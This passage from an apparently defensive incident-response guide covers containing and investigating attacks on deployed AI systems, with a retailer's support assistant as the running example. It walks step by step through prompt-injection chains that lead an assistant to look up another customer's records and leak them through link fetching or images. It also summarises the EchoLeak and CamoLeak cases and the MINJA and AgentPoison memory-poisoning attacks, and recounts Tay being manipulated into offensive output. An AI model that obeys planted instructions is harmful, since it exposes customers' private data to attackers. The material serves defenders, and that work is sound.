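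| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an input pattern | Copies of the known attack email | The same attack in new words | Little, unless honest emails match the pattern |
| Limit or suspend accounts | Repeated attempts by one sender | New accounts, and text already planted in documents | Service, for anyone wrongly suspended |
| Remove one output channel, such as images | Leaks through that channel | Other channels, and false or harmful replies | Pictures in replies |
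| Disable a tool, such as link fetching | Leaks and actions that need the tool | Anything the remaining tools can do | Tasks that depend on the tool |
| Require human approval | Harmful actions that the reviewer recognises | Actions that look normal | Speed |
| Switch to a fallback model | Attacks that work only on the current model | Attacks that work on both models | Some quality |
| Hand the work to people | Attacks on the model | Ordinary fraud aimed at staff | Speed, and perhaps service at night |
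| Close the service | All attacks through the assistant | Harm from data already stolen | Everything the assistant did |

The order can change with the details. Requiring approval for refunds above $500, for example, would bother customers less than disabling refunds altogether.

Pattern blocks are useful in the first few minutes, but new variants easily get past them, as a later section explains. Account limits mainly slow down attackers who need many attempts. With a limit of 50 tries per account per day, an attacker who needs 5,000 tries to get a file past the malware classifier would take 100 days with one account, but only one day with 100 accounts.

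Human approval works best when it covers a few risky actions. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) gives the example of Copilot in Outlook, which can draft an email but leaves the user to approve and send it. Suppose the retailer's assistant drafts 2,000 replies a day. At 30 seconds each, checking them all would take nearly 17 hours, and someone who has approved hundreds of harmless drafts may stop reading them closely. Approval must also come before anything leaves the system. Checking the finished reply is too late if the assistant fetched the attacker's link while writing it.

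Switching to a fallback model helps more against a jailbreak that exploits a gap in one version's safeguards than against prompt injection, because language models in general are vulnerable to prompt injection. People are a better fallback against prompt injection, but there may not be enough of them. If each reply takes six minutes to write, 2,000 replies a day require 25 people working eight hours each. A retailer with five people on duty can write only 400, so it should decide beforehand which customers to answer first.

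### Why cutting off the consequences is more dependable than filtering

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. An input classifier is probabilistic. If an attacker sends 500 versions of an injection and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 per cent. If the retailer has disabled link fetching, none of the 500 can send data out that way.

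The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that developers will ever fully fix the weakness that makes prompt injection possible. Developers can largely prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by keeping commands separate from data, but a language model doesn't separate the two. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable", so it advises operators to reduce both the risk and the impact of an attack. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong choice.

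According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the NCSC also recommends fixed limits on what a model can do and says the model should have no more privileges than the people interacting with it. For the retailer, an assistant reading a customer's email should therefore be able to open only that customer's records.

Filters are still worth having, since they stop some attacks and raise alerts. They matter more against jailbreaks, because when the harmful output is the reply itself, there may be no tool to disable, and the operator has to filter the text or stop answering that kind of question. Even a deterministic block covers only the route its designers anticipated.

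### The attack on the support assistant, step by step

The attack described earlier goes through six steps, most of which the retailer can interrupt.

1. The attacker's email reaches the support inbox. Staff can block the sender or a phrase in the email.
2. The software copies the email into the model's prompt, either at once or later from the retrieval store. An input classifier may reject it, and staff can remove stored copies from the search.
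3. The model treats the hidden text as an instruction. No switch reliably prevents this. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request, but this only lowers the chance of success.
4. The assistant looks up another customer's case. The software can refuse lookups outside the sender's own record.
5. The assistant writes the customer's details into a web address and calls the link-fetching tool. Staff can disable the tool.
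6. The request goes to the attacker's server. A firewall can block connections to unknown addresses, which also helps if the switch at step 5 fails.

Disabling link fetching is the quickest way to stop this leak, but the data could leave by another route. Microsoft lists several routes that researchers have demonstrated. The model might include an image in its reply, so that the reader's browser contacts the attacker's server to load it. It might write a link for the reader to click, or post the data somewhere public with another tool. In principle, the model could leak the data one bit at a time by using or not using a tool whose effects the attacker can see.

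The restriction at step 4 protects other customers' records whichever route the attacker chooses. It requires a reliable way to identify the sender, since anyone can forge the name on an email, and is hard to add during an incident. A retailer that has not built it could turn off case lookup entirely, but replies would then lack details of the customer's order.

The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot followed much the same path, and its last step used an automatically loaded image. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) proposes defences at several points, including isolation within the prompt, stronger filtering and a sandbox for the output. EchoLeak got past three defences in turn, so a retailer should not assume that disabling one narrow function has ended the attack.

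### CoSAI's containment steps for each type of system

CoSAI varies its short-term containment measures according to what the language model is connected to.

For a plain language model, it recommends input validation, content filtering and a lower temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words). The first two can block known attacks. Lowering the temperature makes the output more predictable, but if the model's most likely response is to follow the attacker's instruction, this won't help and could make the attack more reliable.

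For a model that remembers earlier conversations, CoSAI adds resetting that memory, deleting conversation history and isolating sessions from one another. For a system with a retrieval store, the team quarantines the suspect data source and checks what the search returns. For an agent, the team disables tools, tightens authorisation and checks that the agent has only the permissions it needs. An agent that also searches documents needs both sets of measures.

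CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection bases the response on where the malicious text came from. If a user typed it, the team suspends the session and a person reviews the prompts. If it came from a retrieved document, the team filters the document, ranks it lower or removes it. If it is in the agent's own configuration, the team takes the agent offline, which makes sense because a bad configuration affects every conversation. But the steps for retrieved documents don't include restricting the agent's tools, so other copies of the text could still cause harm while staff look for them. The retailer should disable link fetching before searching for the documents.

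### Quarantining memory and retrieval stores

Restarting an AI assistant clears what it was working on, but not its memory and retrieval stores, which are saved in a database. When the assistant starts again, it loads the same records, including any the attacker planted. Replacing the model doesn't help either, because the new model searches the same store.

CoSAI summarises two research attacks that show how planted text can persist. In one, MINJA, an attacker with only an ordinary user's access asks questions that lead the agent to write misleading reasoning into its own memory. The agent later retrieves that reasoning as an example when someone else asks about a related subject. A shopping agent, for instance, recommended products to other shoppers based on reasoning the attacker had planted.

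The other attack, AgentPoison, plants records that the agent retrieves when a request contains a trigger phrase. In tests, three agents retrieved the planted records at least 82 per cent of the time, and the whole attack succeeded at least 63 per cent of the time. Accuracy on normal requests fell by no more than 1 per cent, so ordinary quality checks would probably miss the problem. CoSAI lists these examples under "Real World Cases", but they come from experiments rather than attacks on working businesses.

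To quarantine a record, staff remove it from search but keep it for analysis. In CoSAI's playbook for a poisoned retrieval store, the team removes the suspect item from the index, has a person review it, and rebuilds the index from approved items. The index holds processed copies of each document, often cut into short passages, and these may remain if staff only delete the original. Staff also need to find any summary of the attacker's email that the assistant may have written into a customer's case. The next section covers how to copy the store before anyone changes it.

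If staff can't tell which records are bad, they can quarantine them by source and date. Suppose the retailer's store holds 40,000 documents, of which 1,200 came from outside emails after the first known attack. Removing all 1,200 would take away 3 per cent of the assistant's material, mostly recent cases, and leave the help articles available. The retailer should also stop the assistant from adding new emails to the store, because otherwise the attacker can plant the text again during the clean-up.

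### When the model is a detector

A detector sits between incoming items and the people who want them, so when it is turned off, the surrounding software must either pass everything or block everything. CoSAI's architecture-specific steps don't cover this choice. The right option depends on whether letting harmful items through would do more damage than blocking legitimate ones.

Suppose the company with the malware classifier receives 10,000 files a day, 20 of them malicious. The classifier normally catches 19 and misses the altered password-stealing program. All the figures in the table are invented.

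| Option | Malicious files delivered | Harmless files held or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the classifier on | 1 | 10 |
| Turn it off and pass everything | 20 | 0 |
| Turn it off and block everything | 0 | 9,980 |
| Use last year's model instead | 4 | 50 |
| Use a fixed rule that holds all programs from outside | 2 | 482 |
| Have people check every file | 1 | 9,980 |
| Leave the classifier on and add the fixed rule | 0 | About 490 |

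If the company let every file through, 19 more malicious files would get in. Blocking all files would stop the attack but also most of the company's work. Checking every file by hand, at six minutes each, would take 1,000 hours a day, and people make mistakes too.

Last year's model may catch the altered file, but the company should test it before relying on it. An input that fools one model often fools another trained on similar data, and the older model wasn't trained on this year's malware.

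The best option in this example is to leave the classifier on and hold outside programs for review. Checking all 500 would take 50 hours, but if staff first release the programs that exactly match ones they have already approved, perhaps 50 will remain, which would take five hours.

With fraud detection, by contrast, accepting every payment while the detector is off can cost less than refusing them all. Suppose an online shop takes 100,000 payments a day, averaging $50, and 200 of them are fraudulent. If the shop turns off its detector and accepts everything, it loses $10,000 a day to fraud. If it refuses everything and earns a 10 per cent margin on honest sales, it loses $499,000 a day. On these figures, refusing everything is cheaper only if more than about 9 per cent of payments are fraudulent, which is about 45 times the normal rate.

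Fraudsters may notice that the detector is off and attempt more fraud, so the shop should still limit its possible losses. It could cap the size of each payment from a new customer, run an older detector and have people check the largest orders. It also has more time to respond than the company with the malware problem, because it can often cancel a suspicious order before the goods leave the warehouse, while a password-stealing program can do damage as soon as someone opens it.

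### Microsoft's withdrawal of Tay

In an early case, Microsoft withdrew an entire service, its experimental chatbot Tay. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported that Microsoft introduced Tay on a Wednesday in March 2016 and apologised for its offensive tweets that Friday. Microsoft had already taken the chatbot offline. A spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

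Disabling only part of Tay might not have been enough. eWeek wrote that within hours Tay began repeating offensive remarks and then producing its own. Turning off repetition would have dealt only with the first problem. Blocking the accounts responsible would have been slow on a public network where anyone could join in. Tay's purpose was to entertain people, so withdrawing it caused users little trouble. The decision would be harder for a company whose customers depend on its chatbot for refunds.

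### GitHub's removal of images from Copilot Chat

GitHub, which hosts software projects, switched off much less in 2025. Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, by the researcher who found the flaw, describes an attack on Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers programmers' questions about their code. The researcher hid instructions in a comment on a proposed code change. When another user asked Copilot about the change, Copilot followed the instructions with that user's permissions, which included access to private projects.

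GitHub already had a defence against leaks through images. Browsers could load images only from GitHub's own servers, and its Camo service fetched outside images only from addresses that GitHub had signed. A researcher obtained signed addresses in advance and used them to make Copilot leak private text through the images it displayed. The flaw received a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

GitHub disabled image rendering in Copilot Chat completely and reported that the flaw was fixed as of 14 August. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* adds that GitHub also blocked the use of Camo to leak user content. Programmers could still get answers about their code, presumably the main reason most of them used the chat, but without images.

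Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* describes how GitHub fixed a similar leak in the assistant's code-editor version in 2024 by blocking only images from untrusted sites. That fix would not have stopped CamoLeak, which worked through a trusted service. Removing all images is more dependable because nobody has to predict which trusted site an attacker will misuse.

Removing images doesn't stop hidden text from influencing Copilot's answers. The researcher had also used hidden text to make Copilot recommend a malicious software package and produce links that leaked data when a user clicked them. Those problems require other measures. The researcher had found the flaw in June, and GitHub removed images after receiving the report, so it had time that a team facing a live attack might not have.

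### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT lets users disable risky features before an attack. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 for business and institutional customers and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting for people with high security needs, such as executives, and says that most users don't need it.

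When Lockdown Mode is on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. This interrupts the last step of a data leak, in which the data is sent to the attacker. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also disables agent mode and deep research, and prevents ChatGPT from downloading files or retrieving images from the web. Users can still upload files and generate images, but they lose up-to-date search results and much of ChatGPT's ability to act for them.

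With ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode on, injections can still get in through a stored web page or an uploaded file and cause a wrong answer. The mode does not affect ChatGPT's memory or network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. In workplaces that manage their own accounts, it doesn't automatically disable connected apps. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI advises against allowing any action whose effects an attacker might see. Individual users can turn the mode off for a single chat, which is convenient but removes the protection if that chat includes a malicious page.

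OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents data leaks or report a measured reduction in them, so the case for it rests mainly on its design. The controls behind it are the useful part for incident response, because a provider that can turn off live browsing for one cautious user can probably build a way to turn it off for everyone during an attack.

### What to build before an attack

The retailer can disable link fetching in minutes only if its engineers have already built a separate switch for it. They should also build one for each tool, output channel and document source, and for writing to memory. Each switch has to work in the software around the model, because an attacker's text may override a prompt that tells the model not to fetch links.

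Engineers need to know what else each switch affects. If an assistant uses the same tool to fetch web pages and delivery information, turning it off will also break order tracking. Engineers can decide whether to accept that loss or build a separate connection to the delivery company. After turning the tool off, staff should have the assistant try to fetch a harmless test page and check the network records to confirm that no request went out.

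Microsoft's guidance for developers recommends designing systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed. An agent should receive only the permissions it needs for a task and lose them afterwards, and a human should approve risky actions as a final safeguard. These limits also make containment easier, because an agent with no standing permission to send email can't do much harm while staff work out how to switch it off.

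A fallback needs regular tests too. The retailer could send 1 per cent of its traffic to the fallback model each week to check that it still works with current software, and increase the share in a quiet period to see whether it can handle the load. The retailer should also run saved attack samples against the fallback, without giving it access to real customer data. When Claude Fable 5 went offline, a business that had never tried its product on the older model would have been serving customers with an untested setup.

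CoSAI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, along with hands-on drills in which teams test containment and time it. It also advises organisations to standardise their fallback modes. A useful drill for the retailer would start with a suspicious email at 2 a.m. and require the engineer on duty to turn off link fetching, quarantine the email and hand urgent cases to people. The team should also practise turning everything back on, since staff who doubt they can restore a function may hesitate to disable it.

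## What must be preserved from an attack, and in what order?

After the retailer turns off link fetching, its staff still have to work out how the attack succeeded, whose data it exposed and whether a later repair stops it, and they can only do this from what they saved. A usable attack sample therefore contains the adversarial input and enough context for someone else to run the attack again.

### Why the malicious input is not enough

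Suppose the retailer keeps the attacker's email and nothing else. A week later, an engineer sends it to the assistant and gets an ordinary reply. The model may have responded differently by chance, or the provider may have updated it. A colleague may have reworded the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Or the search may no longer retrieve an old customer case that contained the other half of the attack. The engineer can't tell which, so he doesn't know whether customers are still at risk.

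The email asks for another customer's case, but only the tool records show whether the assistant opened one, whose it was and where the details went. Without those records, the retailer doesn't know which customer to warn.

CoSAI advises teams to keep a language model's raw output, since its replies vary from run to run. Replaying the attack can show what it is capable of, but teams need the original output and tool calls to establish what it did during the incident.

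### A record for the support assistant

The table shows a full attack sample for the retailer's assistant. The incident and its details are invented.

| Field | What the retailer saved | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | The email as the mail server received it, with headers, formatting code and attachments | Copying the visible message can lose the hidden text |
| System prompt | Full text of version 41 | A reworded rule can make the attack work or fail |
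| Retrieved text | Two help articles and one past case, as the software inserted them, with document IDs and order | The attack may depend on a planted passage |
| Tool calls | A lookup of another customer's case, then a request to an unknown address with her name and street in it | They show what leaked and to whom |
| Raw output | The draft reply before any filter or formatting changed it | A filter may have removed a link or image that was part of the attack |
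| Filter result | Input classifier score of 0.12, with blocking at 0.80 | It shows how far the defence was from working |
| Model version | The provider's dated version name | Another version may respond differently |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, maximum reply of 600 words, no fixed random seed | They affect how much the output varies |
| Time and session | 3 March 2026, 02:14:07 UTC, with the session ID | Staff can match the sample to mail and firewall logs |
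| Replay result | 4 successes in 30 runs that morning | It shows how reliably the attack works |

The retailer should also save the whole prompt in the order the model received it, because staff may not be able to rebuild it correctly from the parts.

CoSAI's list of recommended log fields covers most of this record. It also includes the number of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), the response time and a confidence score where the model gives one. The list has no field for sampling settings, although CoSAI separately recommends collecting any parameters used with the model for forensics. A team that built its logs from the list alone could therefore have trouble reproducing an attack.

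CoSAI also recommends recording whether user inputs go into later training data. If the retailer trains its next model on past emails, the attacker's email could be among them, and staff would need to find and remove it.

### The record for a classifier

A malware classifier usually scores measurements that other software has taken from a file, such as the file's size and the system functions it calls. Staff need the original file because they can't recover it from the measurements. They also need to know which version of the measuring software ran, since an update may change the measurements, and therefore the score, for the same file.

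The same applies to images, which a camera system may shrink and compress before passing them to the model. If someone has put stickers on a stop sign to fool the model, the team needs the frame as it left the sensor. A compressed copy may have lost the pattern that caused the error, or the compression may have helped cause it.

The record should include the score and the threshold as well as the verdict. If the altered password-stealing program scored 0.48 against a threshold of 0.50, a slightly lower threshold would have caught it but also caused more false alarms. If it scored 0.03, the company needs a different defence or a retrained model.

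The company should also keep the model file, because it probably can't recreate the model exactly. Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, point out that training starts from random values, takes the examples in random order and runs on hardware whose arithmetic can vary slightly. Their paper covers systems built to do harm, not adversarial inputs, but the difficulty is the same. They also consider a model's actual inputs and outputs more valuable than its training data for reconstructing the model, because the inputs and outputs show the decisions it made.

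In an evasion attack, the classifier passes the malicious file as clean, so the file never reaches quarantine. The company can save a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the contents) of every file it delivers, and keep full copies of outside programs for a limited time. If it receives 500 such programs a day at an average of 20 megabytes, 30 days of copies take up 300 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. When another defence eventually catches the password-stealing program, the company can use the hashes to find which laptops received it.

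### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime copy a machine's memory before its disks and archives, because the memory is lost first. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) propose a similar nine-level order for AI systems, starting with the evidence that disappears fastest.

| Level | Evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
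| 1 | Accelerator memory: the model's working calculations on its specialised chips | New work may overwrite it within a single request |
| 2 | Assembled context: everything the model received as its prompt | Usually gone after the request, unless the software logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Gone unless a capture is already running |
| 4 | Memory of the host computer, including the agent software's current state | Recoverable in principle, but tools for reading it are poor |
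| 5 | Logs of requests, replies and routing | Usually recoverable if someone enabled logging |
| 6 | Retrieval store | Changes as people add, remove or re-index documents |
| 7 | Agent memory and saved records of tool calls | Lasts if the agent software saves it |
| 8 | Model weights, the numbers the model learned in training | Stable, for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and the history of how the developer built the model | The most stable, but usually only the developer has it |

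Investigators should first collect the most volatile evidence they can reach, even if more durable evidence would prove more. In practice, the retailer can hardly collect evidence from the first four levels after an attack, so a team that arrives then will usually begin with the logs at level 5. Those first four levels are most useful to engineers deciding what to log.

A deployer that rents its model, such as a retailer, should replay the attack on the first day instead of leaving the model until last. The weights are stable for the provider, but the deployer could lose access to that version of the model at any time.

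The team's own actions can also destroy evidence. Agent memory comes seventh in the table, but a team about to clear it during containment must copy it first.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". Nobody has yet tested it on a collection of real investigations, so the order of preservation is based on reasoning about how the systems work.

### Who can obtain the evidence

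Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that the party first affected by an incident often cannot get the evidence that would best explain it. The evidence that disappears fastest survives only if someone had already set up logging, and the most durable evidence usually stays with the provider. The next table applies their comparison to the retailer's assistant.

| Evidence | Provider | Deployer | Outside investigator |
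|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and raw outputs | The requests it served, if it kept them | Yes, if it logged them | Replies that users saved |
| Retrieval store and tool records | Only what the deployer shares | Yes | Only what the deployer shares |
| Model version | Yes | The name the provider reports | The reported name, at most |
| Weights and training data | Yes | No | No |

The paper illustrates the differences with an invented case in which a financial firm's assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product. The provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm, which deploys the model, shows that a suspicious document in its retrieval store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that its transaction checks ran as configured. This supports a medium-confidence finding about what happened inside its own system. A regulator can show that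 the assistant behaved badly but not whether the model or its inputs were to blame, and the provider has already updated the model.

The provider has the best evidence in that case because the fault is in the training data. For a prompt injection, the most useful evidence is the assembled prompt and the tool calls, and the retailer can have both if it prepares. The customer whose address leaked has neither, so she depends on the retailer to keep the records and tell her what they show.

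No standard process exists for getting evidence from a provider. The retailer's contract could require the provider to preserve requests when asked and to give notice before changing the model. Without such terms, the retailer should ask the provider to preserve the requests on the first day, before the provider's logs expire.

### Copying evidence without delaying containment

CoSAI advises copying evidence first, while Microsoft advises containing the attack first. A team can usually follow both if it checks whether the containment step would destroy evidence. Turning off link fetching changes one setting and erases nothing, so the retailer should do it at once and copy the evidence afterwards. Restarting the assistant, clearing its memory or deleting documents erases evidence, so the retailer should make a copy before taking any of those steps.

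How much to copy before disabling a function depends on the expected loss from waiting. In the earlier example, disabling link fetching prevented an expected loss of $10,800 an hour, or $180 a minute. Saving the current session first would take two minutes and cost $360, while copying every log would take two hours and cost $21,600, mostly to customers. The logs would still be there after link fetching was disabled.

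Continuous logging removes most of the conflict between preserving evidence and responding quickly. If the software saves each prompt, output and tool call to separate storage as it happens, the engineer on duty can respond to an alarm without copying these records first.

The team can also divert traffic away from the affected instance, which is one running copy of the assistant's software. New emails go to a fresh instance with link fetching off. Staff cut the old instance's outside connections but leave it switched on, because a shutdown would erase its memory. Watching an attacker exposes more customers, and this does not. But if the model runs on the provider's computers, the retailer can preserve only its own software. A fresh instance that searches the same retrieval store can still find the same planted text.

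Staff can preserve the shared store with a snapshot, a copy of the data as it stood at one moment. Many databases can make one while they continue to run. Staff take the snapshot, note the time and then remove the suspect documents from the live search. They should also snapshot the assistant's configuration before colleagues change it.

### How many replays are enough

Staff should replay an attack in a test copy of the system with invented customers, where the link-fetching tool records each request without sending it. They should decide beforehand what counts as a successful attack, which for the retailer would be a request that contains another customer's details.

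If the attack works with probability p in each run, it fails in all of n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once, the team needs (1 − p)^n to be no more than 0.05, which gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

When p is 0.1, the result is 28.4, so the team needs 29 runs.

| Chance that the attack works in one run | Runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
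| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When an attack's success rate, p, is low, the number of tries needed is roughly 3 divided by p. The team has to choose the smallest p that would still worry it, which depends on how often the attacker can try. Twenty-nine failures in a row are fairly good evidence that an attack works less than one time in ten. But an attack that works one time in a hundred would fail 29 times in a row about 75 per cent of the time, and an attacker who sent 1,000 emails could still expect ten successes.

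In the sample record, the attack worked in 4 of 30 runs. The best estimate of its success rate is 13 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 4 to 31 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of reproducing the attack at least once requires 21 runs at the best estimate and 74 at the low end, so it is safer to plan for 74.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that p stays the same. If staff fix the random seed, which makes the model's random choices repeat, or if the software returns a stored reply, 29 runs may provide no more information than one. If new documents enter the retrieval store between runs, p may change. A classifier normally needs only one run.

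### When the provider changes the model

More runs don't help if the model has changed. A provider may update or retire a model without telling customers, sometimes without changing its name. Suppose the email worked 30 per cent of the time on the old version and works 1 per cent of the time on the new one. An investigator who runs it 29 times on the new version has a 75 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time, and may conclude that the attack never worked. The team may also think that its own repair stopped the attack when the provider's update did.

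Claude Fable 5, for example, returned to service after its suspension with a new classifier, so anyone who had waited until then to replay an attack would have been testing a different system.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun want investigators to have "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration, retrieved material and serving conditions that produced it. A version name in a log is weaker evidence, because the deployer has to trust the provider that it is accurate.

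For now, the retailer can use a dated model version, if the provider offers one, and replay any attack within hours. It can also run 50 harmless test prompts several times a week and save the replies. If the replies change sharply but the retailer's settings have not, the provider has probably changed something. The test may miss small changes, so it serves only as a warning.

### Proving that nobody has altered the evidence

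According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the usual practice for digital evidence is to hash each item on collection, store it where nobody can change it and log every transfer. The same method works for model weights and saved emails. If one character of an email changes, its hash will almost certainly change too, so anyone can check later that a copy matches the original. Staff should store the hashes separately from the evidence, because an intruder who can alter both could replace the hash to match the altered item.

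A hash doesn't prove that the evidence was correct when it was collected. If someone copied only the email's visible text, the hash will still match that incomplete copy. The chain of custody helps by recording who held the evidence and what they did with it. An entry might record that an engineer exported the email from the mail server at 02:41, calculated its hash and put it in restricted storage, and that an analyst took a working copy at 09:10. The team should also log its containment steps, so that nobody later mistakes a document that staff removed for one that the attacker deleted.

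For a retrieval store, the hash covers only the snapshot. The live store keeps changing and will soon differ from it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun regard custody of such changing evidence as an unsolved problem.

### Personal data and retention

A useful log of the support assistant contains names, addresses and complaints from people who had nothing to do with any attack. A store of every customer conversation is an attractive target for thieves, perhaps more so than the assistant itself. This risk is a greater constraint than storage costs, since six months of complete records take up about 18 gigabytes at 50 kilobytes for each of 2,000 replies a day.

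The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. CoSAI advises deciding on retention when designing the system. The retailer might delete the text of prompts after 30 days but keep times, session IDs, document IDs and tool names for another five months. When it declares an incident, it would suspend deletion for the sessions involved. If it discovered an attack 60 days after it happened, it could still see which case the assistant opened, but it could not replay the attack.

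Removing personal data from a sample can also stop it from reproducing the attack. If an analyst deletes the victim's name, the model receives a different prompt and may respond differently. It is better to replace the name with an invented one of the same form, then replay the sample to check that it still works. The original can stay encrypted and accessible only to the few people who need it.

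### Handling captured attacks safely

A captured prompt injection can still work. If an analyst pastes the attacker's email into an AI tool and asks for a summary, the tool may follow the hidden instructions. CoSAI recommends using AI to summarise evidence, but warns that such tools can become targets and suggests using isolated environments. An analysis tool should have no access to mail, customer records or the internet. Staff should also check its summary against the original, because the attacker might have included an instruction to report the email as harmless.

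The attack can also spread by accident. An engineer might forward the email to a colleague whose assistant reads incoming mail, or attach it to a case file that the retailer's search indexes. The second mistake would put the text back into the retrieval store that staff had just cleaned. The retailer should keep samples in encrypted archives outside any collection that an AI system can search.

Staff should view a suspicious email as plain text, because displaying it normally may load an image from the attacker's server and reveal that someone is investigating. They should take the usual malware precautions with the altered password-stealing program, including storing it in an encrypted archive and examining it on an isolated machine. Sharing samples outside the company carries other risks, which a later section covers.

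### What investigators can recover from Microsoft Copilot

In June 2026, Microsoft published a playbook for investigating Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services. According to Microsoft's announcement, investigators first establish who used the system, when and through which service. They then look at what the system accessed, and finally weigh alerts against the rest of the activity.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot's audit records include the user, the time, the application and the files, emails or other items that Copilot accessed. They also include sensitivity labels, the model's name and version, and whether a policy blocked access to an item. Separate fields show whether Microsoft's detectors found an injection in one of those items or a jailbreak attempt in the user's prompt.

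TechInformed, a trade publication, quotes the playbook as stating that "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text." A Microsoft guide to hunting through these logs gives the same warning. An investigator who has only the audit log can often establish which documents Copilot opened but not what it wrote about them. For the text, the playbook refers investigators to Microsoft's Purview eDiscovery, which searches an organisation's stored content, and DSPM for AI, which monitors data security.

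The log identifies each document but doesn't save its contents. If the attacker edits a shared file after the attack, an investigator who follows the log will find the harmless version. The common fields in Microsoft's documentation also don't include the system prompt or the sampling settings. The log is therefore more useful for working out whose data an attack may have exposed than for replaying the attack.

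According to TechInformed, the playbook treats a positive jailbreak flag as a possible attack that needs checking. It also treats more than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour as unusual, but notes that heavy users and automated work can produce the same pattern. A negative flag is weak evidence that no attack occurred, because the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's injection classifiers and a flag that relied on them would presumably have stayed negative.

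For Azure, the playbook suggests looking for related events within an hour. If an alert flags login credentials in a model's response and someone then lists the service's access keys, an attacker may be using the stolen credentials. The company should replace the exposed credentials even if it finds no such activity. The playbook also includes a search for agents that people can use without signing in, because investigators may be unable to link activity on those agents to a named person.

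All this requires preparation. TechInformed reports that the full method depends on four Microsoft security products and high-level administrator permissions. Microsoft logs its own Copilots automatically once an organisation has enabled auditing. For AI applications from other companies, audit records exist only if an administrator has already turned on a paid option, which keeps them for 180 days.

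### Logging and incident reports under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For most systems, the article doesn't list the fields to record, so a provider could perhaps comply without saving everything needed for a replay. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers.

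Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't have all the facts in time can send an incomplete report first. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun note, a deployer that can't reach the provider must report the incident itself.

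Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate without delay, but the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, the provider of the hiring tool that an applicant manipulated with hidden text in his CV could suspend the tool and save the model, settings and logs. It would have to inform the authority before retraining the model to test a theory about the cause. The provider has to give notice but doesn't need permission, so the rule need not hold up an urgent repair for long. The limit applies to investigations, and Article 20 separately requires the provider to immediately correct a system that doesn't comply. Saving a copy of the original system makes it easier to meet both duties.

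Articles 12, 19 and 26 start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, the same dates given earlier for the duties to suspend. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postpones the part of the Act that contains these articles. Article 73 is in a different part, which the regulation doesn't postpone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) explains that the general start date hasn't changed except where the law sets a specific one, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, gives the general date as 2 August 2026.

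Article 73 therefore appears to be in force already. However, it applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those the EU postponed, so the article seems to bind no one before December 2027. The European Commission's (2025) notice about draft guidance on reporting, *AI Act*, doesn't resolve this because it was published before the postponement, when the Commission expected the duty to begin in August 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, the draft defines serious incidents more precisely and covers overlaps with other reporting laws.

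The amending regulation also exempts many older systems. A hiring tool put on the market before December 2027 generally won't be subject to these duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Providers of some systems, including many in which one company develops both the model and the product, will report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

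## What can analysts learn from attack samples?

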